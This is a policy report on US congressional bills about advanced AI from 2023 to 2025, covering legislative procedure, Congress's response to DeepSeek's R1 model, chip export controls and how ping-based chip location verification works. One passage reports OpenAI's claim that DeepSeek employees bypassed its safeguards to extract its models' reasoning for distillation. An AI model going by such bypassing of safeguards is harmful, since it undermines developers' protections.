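# Competition bills and risk bills on advanced AI in the US Congress, 2023–2025

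## How AI bills move through Congress, and the two kinds compared

Between 2023 and 2025, members of Congress introduced two main kinds of bill on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train on thousands of specialised chips. Sponsors of one kind wanted to keep the United States ahead of China, chiefly by controlling where American AI chips go. Sponsors of the other wanted to reduce the technology's dangers, chiefly by requiring developers to submit their systems to federal tests. A separate group of proposals would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws, and Congress rejected that idea twice in 2025. Bills rarely become law, and none of the best-known bills in any group had done so by the end of 2025. One of the chip bills had passed the Senate, but the main testing bill had not reached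 a committee vote.

### From introduction to signature

Congress has two chambers, the 435-member House of Representatives and the 100-member Senate. Both must pass identical text before a bill reaches the president. Only a member can introduce a bill, and its number begins with H.R. if it started in the House or S. if it started in the Senate. Sponsors often arrange for a colleague to introduce the same text in the other chamber so work can begin in both.

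The next step is referral to committee. In the House, the Speaker, who leads the majority party, sends the bill to every committee with authority over some part of it. The Senate normally picks the one committee whose subject dominates the bill. The choice is less obvious for AI than for a subject like veterans' benefits, because no committee in either chamber has sole authority over AI. A bill on chip exports goes to Foreign Affairs in the House and to Banking in the Senate, while a bill on testing AI models is more likely to go to the Senate Commerce Committee.

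A bill's fate in committee depends largely on the committee's chair. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides which bills get formal attention. The chair may hold a hearing, at which agencies, companies and advocacy groups testify, but a bill can move without one. The more important step is the markup, a meeting where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A bill that passes this final vote is called "reported". Most bills never get a markup, and few are voted down in committee because chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win it.

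Bills reported by a committee go on a calendar, but that doesn't guarantee them a floor vote. In the House, majority leaders choose which bills reach the floor, mainly by one of two routes. Most go under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments from the floor, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. This suits bills that both parties support. For the rest, the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the 13 seats, sets the terms of debate for each bill, which can then pass by a simple majority.

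Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. Ending debate on most questions takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, so a minority can hold up a bill indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. It also takes several days of floor time. The Senate can move faster by unanimous consent, but any senator can object, and leaders often do not ask for it when they know a colleague will. A single senator can therefore stop a minor bill and make a major one take days of floor time.

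If the chambers pass different versions, they either send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, and each chamber then votes on the result. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely happens, so sponsors have to consider the president's position well before the final vote.

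### How few bills become law

In 2025, most bills in Congress stalled in the committee where they started, and most of the rest stalled in the other chamber. Members introduced 10,488 bills that year, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Committees reported 572 of them, or about 5 percent, to the chamber where they began. The two chambers passed 484 of their own bills, 375 in the House and 109 in the Senate. The Senate passed only 34 House bills, and the House passed only 18 Senate bills.

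About 1.7 percent of the bills introduced in the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, became law. The National Archives' *118th Congress* list shows 274 laws enacted. House bill numbers ran up to H.R. 10564, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) for the closing day. Senate bill numbers reached at least S. 5649, which appears in the *Environment Energy Congressional Round Up* (2024), a newsletter from the environmental policy institute EESI. Together, the two chambers introduced about 16,200 bills.

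The 119th Congress, which runs from January 2025 to January 2027, has done worse so far. Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026) counts 121 laws enacted by mid-October 2026, the second-lowest total at that point in four decades. Mundo Now's *US Congress on Track to Be Least Productive* (2026) counts, as of 2 October, 16,823 bills and joint resolutions, which are nearly identical to bills. That would put the share enacted at about 0.7 percent. The share should rise, because 168 of the previous Congress's 274 laws came after Election Day, when members no longer had to worry about the election. Bills lapse only when their Congress ends, so a bill that had not advanced by December 2025 could still become law.

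In Congress, 98 percent of bills fail, so it is hard to show from a few dozen AI bills of each kind that risk-driven or competition-driven bills did unusually badly. Progress short of enactment, such as a markup or a vote in one chamber, is a better basis for comparing the two.

Counting laws also misses a good deal, because text from one bill often becomes law inside another. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024), a research group at the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, found that 36 Senate bills that got past committee in the 2017–2018 Congress became law because their language was included in a larger package. In the 2021–2022 Congress, 102 did.

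### The bills that have to pass

Those packages are usually must-pass bills, which Congress is expected to enact every year or by some deadline, and to which members attach other measures. The best known is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Each NDAA is named for the fiscal year (FY) it covers, and President Trump signed the FY2026 act in December 2025. Members have long used the NDAA for purposes well beyond the armed forces. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, cites the FY2019 act, which in effect barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the FY2026 act. Most concern the Pentagon's own use of AI. For example, Section 1532 forbids the department to use systems from the Chinese developer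 DeepSeek but allows case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

In the National Archives' *119th Congress* list, the 72 laws of the 2025 session fill 2,008 pages, and the NDAA takes up 1,259 of them. Its number, S. 1071, originally belonged to a short bill about removing one man's remains from a veterans' cemetery. Negotiators replaced that bill's text with their own because the bill was already well along in the process.

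H.R. 1, the tax and spending act of July 2025, accounts for another 330 pages. Congress passed it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without needing 60 votes to end debate. The Byrd Rule limits such a bill to budget matters and gives senators a way to strike out anything else. Supporters of a federal bar on state AI laws first tried to pass it through reconciliation, then through the defense bill.

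### Export controls, preemption and AGI

Export controls are rules under which the Commerce Department licenses or forbids sales of listed goods abroad. Since October 2022, the department has applied them to the most powerful AI chips bound for China. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. The chip bills would write further restrictions into law. The two most important in 2025 are the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act. The Chip Security Act centers on location verification, a technical or physical check that an exported chip is where its seller says it is. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers a chance to buy advanced chips before exporters could ship them to China and other countries of concern.

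Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Congress can replace the state rules with a federal standard or put nothing in their place. The 2025 proposal known as the moratorium was closer to the second approach. It would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years, ten in the version the House passed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Neither term has a settled legal definition, which is a problem when a bill attaches duties to one of them. Section 1535 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act, for example, now requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for AGI.

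### Which bill belongs to which kind

A competition-driven bill is one whose stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China or another rival in AI. A risk-driven bill is one whose stated purpose is to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Bills to bar state AI laws form a third group because they mainly affect the states and their sponsors justify them in several ways. This report classifies bills by the purpose stated in their text, usually in the title, findings or opening sections, not by sponsors' public remarks.

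Two people who apply the test to the same bill will mostly agree. Its weakness is that it sorts bills by their arguments, not their sponsors' motives. A senator who worries about losing control of AI, but thinks colleagues will vote only for measures against China, has good reason to mention competition with China in the first paragraph. The test then counts the bill as competition-driven, which is probably right for studying whether that argument wins votes.

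Some bills fit two groups. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. Its title suggests a competition bill, but most of its text is about creating a federal office to guard against AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or mount cyberattacks. Representative Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, of September 2025, combines the aim of American leadership with a halt on state AI laws. A few AI measures fit none of the groups. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, addresses a harm from AI but has little to do with advanced systems.

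The two main kinds of bill also require different things of government. Chip bills build on a licensing system that the Commerce Department already runs, and they bind companies that sell hardware. Risk-driven bills on testing would bind the developers of AI models and make mandatory what is now voluntary. The federal office that tests such models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is also in the Commerce Department and works by agreement with the companies. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Tightening an existing power is easier than creating one, which is a reason to expect chip bills to move faster, regardless of views on China.

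### The people

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, were the leading sponsors of risk bills. Together they ran the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology in 2023.

On chips, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who entered the Senate in 2025, led the GAIN AI Act. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, backed it. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the House version, joined by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist and chip designer.

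Different members led the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, led the Senate push for it. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed him. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated with Cruz over the text and then moved to strike it. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired the bipartisan task force on AI in 2024 and argued for a single federal standard. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sits with him on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which wrote the House version of the moratorium.

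David Sacks, a venture investor, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He argued for limits on state AI laws and for selling American chips widely abroad, and several Republicans on this list disagreed with him.

### Main events, September 2023 to December 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley publish a framework for licensing developers of advanced AI |
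| 15 May 2024 | A bipartisan Senate group under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer issues its AI policy roadmap |
| December 2024 | Romney and colleagues introduce the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model; Trump takes office and revokes President Biden's AI order |
| May 2025 | Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act, and Huizenga the House version |
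| 19 May 2025 | Trump signs the Take It Down Act |
| 22 May 2025 | The House passes H.R. 1 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate strikes the moratorium, 99 to 1 |
| 19 August 2025 | Trump signs a two-page act that makes Commerce report to Congress on export licensing |
| 29 September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
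| 9 October 2025 | The Senate passes its version of the FY2026 NDAA with the GAIN AI Act inside |
| 18 December 2025 | Trump signs the FY2026 NDAA, without the GAIN AI Act or a bar on state AI laws |

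## How Congress reacted to DeepSeek in early 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, financed by the investment fund High-Flyer, released R1, an AI model that rivaled the best American ones. DeepSeek said it had trained on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just outside American export controls, and widely repeated reports put the cost at $6 million. As CyberScoop explains, that sum covered only the final training run and left out much larger earlier costs. Investors still questioned whether American companies needed to spend so much on chips. Technology stocks fell into what Northeastern University called a "tailspin", and DeepSeek's free chatbot became the most-downloaded app in the United States. President Trump said the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries" (Claims Journal, 2025).

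### Bills and letters, January to April

On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill's text does not mention DeepSeek, but his office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), linked it to the company and to the fall in technology stocks. The bill would cut most AI ties between the United States and China. After 180 days, it would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property from China and exporting it there. Americans could not do AI research in China or with a Chinese university, company or agency. After a year, they could not invest in or lend to Chinese AI firms that help the military, build surveillance tools or take part in human rights abuses. Violating the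 research ban would carry a fine of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual.

The bill defines "intellectual property" to include any copyrighted work that could contribute to AI, so the import ban would arguably cover a Chinese research paper on machine learning. It would also seem to cover downloading R1, since DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to use. Willful violators would face the criminal penalties in export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison. Gupta and Reddie argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that the bill would hurt the American technical lead it was meant to protect.

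Other members wrote to the administration, which had ordered a review of export controls on the day R1 came out. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, led the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a letter to the national security adviser, released on 30 January in the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), they asked him to consider controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China, and it was well suited to inference (running a trained model). They also wanted strict licensing for countries such as Singapore and a bar on federal purchases of Chinese AI models.

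On 3 February Warren and Hawley (2025) wrote to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. They too asked for limits on the H20, and for rules requiring sellers to check who their customers were. They also asked him to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to govern chip exports worldwide. Lutnick had already told senators at his confirmation hearing that DeepSeek "found their ways around" the controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025).

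The narrowest response was H.R. 1121, the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and 16 colleagues introduced on 7 February. It would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules requiring executive agencies to remove the DeepSeek app, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Gottheimer called the app "a five-alarm national security fire" after researchers found code in it that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. The bill was modeled on a December 2022 law that took TikTok off federal devices, as Nover explains in *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*. The Senate companion bill is S. 765, according to WeVote's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

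Obernolte chaired a House Science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April. The law firm Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the witnesses warned members not to dismiss Chinese progress as imitation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the strongest warning. A section of the *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) is titled "China Has Caught Up", and Bloomberg Law's *China's AI Rise Flagged as Risk as US Lacks a Federal Framework* (2025) quotes him telling members that "traditional containment strategies won't work".

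Meanwhile, Nvidia's H20 chip was still on sale. On 15 April Warren wrote to Lutnick again about reports that the Commerce Department had shelved plans to restrict the chip after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner with Trump (Senate Banking Committee 2025). She cited estimates that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. At about the same time, the department imposed a license requirement, which the law firm Mintz (2025) describes as the Trump administration's first new limit on Nvidia's exports. The potential cost to Nvidia was $5.5 billion, according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*.

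### The Select Committee's report

On 16 April the House Select Committee on the CCP released *DeepSeek Unmasked*, Congress's longest report on the company in these months. It makes four findings, some better supported than others.

The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China. The company's privacy policy supports this, since it states that DeepSeek stores user data on servers there. The committee also pointed to code linked to China Mobile, but conceded that the extent of the data transmission was unconfirmed. It also found that DeepSeek alters or suppresses 85 percent of its answers on politically sensitive topics to suit the Chinese government.

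The committee also judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but was also in a position to know. The committee called the practice unlawful in its summary, but the evidence it presented was of a breach of OpenAI's terms of use, which is a contract matter.

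Finally, the committee found that DeepSeek appeared to rely on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States "currently" restricted, meaning as of April 2025. Some of them might have been legal when DeepSeek bought them. The committee took its numbers from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips.

The committee's first set of recommendations dealt mostly with chips. The committee asked for more money for the export control bureau, wider export limits that would cover the H20 chip, and rewards for whistleblowers. It wanted the Commerce Department to require location verification before licensing exports of restricted chips to countries where diversion to China was likely. The same set also included a proposed ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models, and proposed security standards to stop foreign companies from copying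 or stealing American models.

A second set of recommendations concerned "strategic surprise". The committee wanted national security agencies to monitor China's progress toward AGI and write contingency plans for the problems that progress might cause. It also wanted the government to evaluate frontier models, the most capable ones, "for safety and security". Sponsors of risk bills wanted similar evaluations, but the committee's reason was that China might reach AGI first.

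### Did the controls fail, or did they leak?

Warren, Hawley, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi all wanted tighter export controls. Warren and Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure", which they blamed on delay, lobbying and smuggling. They wrote that with prompt and proper enforcement DeepSeek "would likely not have been able to train R1 as effectively". Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that they rejected the argument that DeepSeek cast doubt on the controls.

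The more radical view, that export controls cannot hold China back, came mainly from witnesses such as Thierer. One point in its favor was that DeepSeek had produced a competitive model more than two years after the first controls took effect. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University told the April hearing that in a technological cold war "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better". A shortage of chips may have pushed DeepSeek's engineers to use efficient methods they would otherwise have neglected.

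Members who thought the export controls worked but leaked could cite Liang, who had acknowledged that the American "embargo on high-end chips" was a major obstacle for DeepSeek. They also had evidence of leaks, including smuggling through third countries. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter, but that figure is weak evidence on its own. Companies can pay for chips in one country and use them in another, and most of those chips went elsewhere. Police in Singapore had also arrested at least nine people over alleged chip smuggling. The committee wrote that three people faced charges over exports to DeepSeek, but the headline of the Reuters story it cited was more careful, referring to fraud that media reports linked to Nvidia chips.

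Chinese companies could also legally buy weaker chips. Nvidia designed the H800 in response to the October 2022 controls, and the Biden administration took a year to restrict its sale. The SemiAnalysis estimate shows how much of DeepSeek's chip supply these legal sales could explain.

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number at DeepSeek | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a license |
|---|---|---|
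| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

By these numbers, five-sixths of DeepSeek's chips were types that Nvidia could legally sell to China at some point. DeepSeek might have bought some of them after the cutoff, though, and the table is one firm's estimate.

Better evidence came in January 2026, when Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick about records that Nvidia had given his committee. The letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes an internal Nvidia report that fully training V3, the model underneath R1, took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. Ten thousand H800s could do that in under 12 days, so DeepSeek would not have needed smuggled chips for the run. Nvidia's staff had also helped DeepSeek use the hardware more efficiently, when DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist. Moolenaar cited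 no independent check of the training figure, which leaves out earlier experiments and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. The records don't show whether DeepSeek also had smuggled H100s.

The best evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. Smuggling and legal sales need different policy responses. Location verification could help catch a smuggled H100, but it would not have stopped Nvidia from shipping H800s to China with the government's permission. Only a faster or stricter rule could have done that.

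### How much did DeepSeek change?

DeepSeek gave members a vivid example, but most of the policies they proposed in response predated it. The chip controls dated from 2022, and the device bill followed the model of the existing TikTok ban. Warren and Hawley cited an October 2023 think tank report on AI chip smuggling. At the April hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said members had understood in the previous Congress that American leadership was under threat, and that DeepSeek had made the threat "plain as day" (Lofgren, 2025).

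DeepSeek's influence on the Chip Security Act, the location verification bill that Cotton and Huizenga introduced in May 2025, is harder to judge. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, Moolenaar's committee presented it as a response to concerns in the DeepSeek report, according to Asianet Newsable. But in their own announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Foreign Affairs members talked about the Chinese military, smuggling and Trump's AI plan, and did not mention DeepSeek. The timing and the shared idea of location verification make some influence plausible, but the bill had other justifications.

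The H20 limits were the quickest result on chips, but in July 2025 the administration decided to allow the sales again. Schumer, Warren and three other Democratic senators objected in a letter, and Hawley called the decision "not my favorite thing", according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025).

Few members, if any, responded to DeepSeek by calling for mandatory tests of American models. They mostly described the dangers of a Chinese product, such as spying, censorship and weak security. In an August letter published by Senator Young's office (2025), senators raised the risk to Americans' data and reports that DeepSeek was helping China's military. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a testing bill that September, but they had published their plan for licensing AI developers in 2023, long before R1. Hawley's response to DeepSeek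 focused on competition with China, and he left his concern about advanced AI itself for a separate bill.

### The ban that became law

Congress enacted one direct response, Section 1532 of the FY2026 NDAA. The section (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*) gave the defense secretary 30 days to require the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from the department's systems and devices. The ban extends to companies that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. Contractors may not use these systems in their work for the department. Waivers are available for research, testing, counterterrorism, intelligence work or critical missions, but the secretary must then take steps to limit the risk.

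Under the enacted text, only the ban on DeepSeek and High-Flyer is automatic. For other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the secretary must consider excluding products that he determines are a risk to national security. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the section more broadly, as a prohibition on AI from those four countries, and the Congressional Research Service gives a similar description.

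Section 1532 also covers more AI than the device bill of February 2025, H.R. 1121, but fewer agencies. H.R. 1121 targets the DeepSeek app and later apps or services from High-Flyer, which might leave an agency free to run a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own computers. Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, however the Defense Department obtains it. It applies only to that department, though a separate provision of the same act deals with the intelligence agencies. Civilian agencies have no equivalent statutory ban. H.R. 1121 would create one, but in July 2026 it was still in the House Oversight Committee, according to *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* on the bill tracker PolicySoup. Hawley's S. 321 was also still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup.

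## The case for the chip bills: the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act

The Chip Security Act targets the smuggling of American chips to China, and the GAIN AI Act targets legal sales. The sponsors of both bills believe a shortage of computing power is the main thing holding back Chinese AI.

### Why supporters want to control chips

Building an advanced AI model takes data, skilled engineers and a great deal of computing power. The United States can't do much to keep the first two from China. Researchers publish their methods, companies release model weights, and China trains plenty of engineers. The chips that provide computing power are easier to control because they are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, sell and ship, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

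A shortage of chips slows a developer down. For example, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 116 days on 1,000 H800s and under 12 days on 10,000. A company with fewer chips can still train a model, but it tries fewer designs, waits longer for each result and has less computing power left for customers.

FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, gives evidence that the shortage is real. It quotes an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. FDD Action adds that Chinese technology founders say their progress is limited mainly by computing power, not money or engineers. The founders' remarks may be the better evidence, since the founders have no interest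 in promoting American export controls. McGuire's figure for 2027 is a forecast, and his estimate compares individual chips. A Chinese company can make up some of the difference by linking more of the weaker chips, if Chinese factories can produce enough of them.

Members of Congress argued for the bills mostly in terms of rivalry with China. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee release, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the committee, said of the Chip Security Act, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race", and Moolenaar praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". Banks and Warren made a similar argument in November 2026 for the AI Overwatch Act, a later bill that would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. They said Congress should "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips", in a joint statement quoted in The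 Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Supporters of the Chip Security Act also had to show that smuggling was large enough to matter. FDD Action cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It also cites a February 2026 Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. If Reuters was right, that model is a better argument for location verification than DeepSeek's V3, which the company could have trained entirely on legal H800s. But $1 billion is much less than the $16 billion of H20 chips that Chinese companies had ordered legally, according to estimates Warren cited.

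Criminal cases gave the Chip Security Act momentum in 2026. A week before the House committee took it up, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. It also cites an alleged plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. At more than $280,000 each, these were probably servers holding several chips apiece.

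The Chip Security Act is an attempt to find out where advanced chips go. Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that "we have no idea where they go".

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 8 May 2025. Huizenga introduced the House version a week later with seven cosponsors, and the eight sponsors were split evenly between the parties. Huizenga said that "we must employ safeguards to help ensure export controls are not being circumvented", according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster said the country had "the technical tools to prevent powerful AI technology from getting into the wrong hands".

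The Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) identifies the chips it covers by their category on the Commerce Department's export control list. Category 3A090 contains the most powerful AI chips, and 4A090 contains computers built around them. The bill adds two related categories for products that the department lists elsewhere but that perform just as well. It also covers any successor category, so renumbering the list would not exempt any chips.

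The Chip Security Act would give the commerce secretary 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered product before anyone exports it, reexports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The rule has no exception for allies. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, such as a seal. The secretary would have to rely on techniques that were already "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so the department couldn't wait for chipmakers to design a better chip.

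The same 180-day deadline applies to a duty to report. Anyone with a license or other authorization to export the chips would have to tell the department promptly on receiving credible information of any of the following:

- the chip is somewhere other than the place named in the license application
- someone other than the approved user has it
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by faking its location

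Location checks would produce a good deal of such information, though this provision doesn't require exporters to look for it. The department could also verify the location and ownership of exported chips itself and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it.

Cotton's bill would also require studies that could lead to stricter rules. Within a year, the Commerce and Defense departments would assess whether chips need further protections, including ways to prevent tampering, ways to verify what work a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. For each method, they would estimate the cost, any loss of performance, any new security weakness, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it. If the commerce secretary found a further protection appropriate, the Commerce Department would have two more years to require it. Starting two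 years after enactment, the secretary would also report to Congress every year on new technology and could recommend looser export rules for countries that receive chips with good protections.

Supporters present that last provision as a reason for companies to accept the bill. In the press release *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, Senator Tom Cotton said the new measures would let the country "expand access to U.S. technology without compromising our national security". The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* calls this "trusted trade" and notes that the bill does not prescribe a particular technology. An official might, for instance, approve a large sale to a Gulf state more readily if the department could check later that the chips were still there.

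The direct cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget analyst, estimates that the House bill would require ten more employees and $12 million over 2026–2031. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), CBO also expects the bill to lead the department to deny more export licenses. It does not estimate what chipmakers would spend on verification, because exporting these chips already requires a license and new license conditions don't count as a mandate under the budget rules.

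### How a ping shows where a chip is

The method that supporters discuss most is ping-based, or delay-based, location verification. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip controls, explains it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a signal. The chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key, which proves that this particular chip answered. If the server includes a new random number in each signal and the chip has to sign it, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

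maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back.

Suppose an exporter has a license to ship chips to a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is about 30 km away in Singapore. The chip's reply arrives after 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the signal covered at most 1,500 km round trip, and the chip is no more than 750 km from Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through fiber-optic cable, where light travels about a third more slowly. The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen or anywhere else in mainland China.

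A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up. If he used a small computer in Singapore to relay the server's messages to a chip in Shenzhen, the extra distance would still lengthen the delay. To make the chip appear to be in Singapore, he would need to steal its secret key or fool the software that uses the key. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the right-leaning technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof parts in the chip. It argues that pinging is still a cheap deterrent because the operators of a large illegal data center would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

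The method is much better at ruling out China than at confirming an address. In the example, the chip could be in Johor or in a warehouse on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. A delay of 40 milliseconds would allow for a distance of 6,000 km, which includes nearly all of China, but a congested network could cause the same delay, so the server would have to try again and keep the fastest reply. Pings also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent computing time on the Johor chips over the internet, and the chips would still pass every check. The White House addressed that gap by adding provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centers to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times.

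Chips can't reply to pings while they are in boxes, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that pinging reveals little during shipping and storage. It suggests using pings as the routine check and adding a video call or an inspector's visit when something looks wrong. Video alone is risky because a smuggler could stage the scene or generate it with AI. The warehouse of dummy servers shows why pings are useful alongside visits, since a dummy with the right label may fool an inspector but can't sign the reply to a ping.

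Whether chipmakers could do this on a large scale was in dispute. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, Transformer reports. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But in December 2025 Nvidia had already introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence, and it confirmed that the tool could show which country a customer's chips were in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That makes Foster's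 account plausible, though a tool for willing customers does not have to withstand smugglers' attempts to defeat it.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

The May 2025 House version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had the same 180-day requirement as Cotton's bill. House drafters loosened it in several steps over the next year. Huizenga said in March 2026 that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback.

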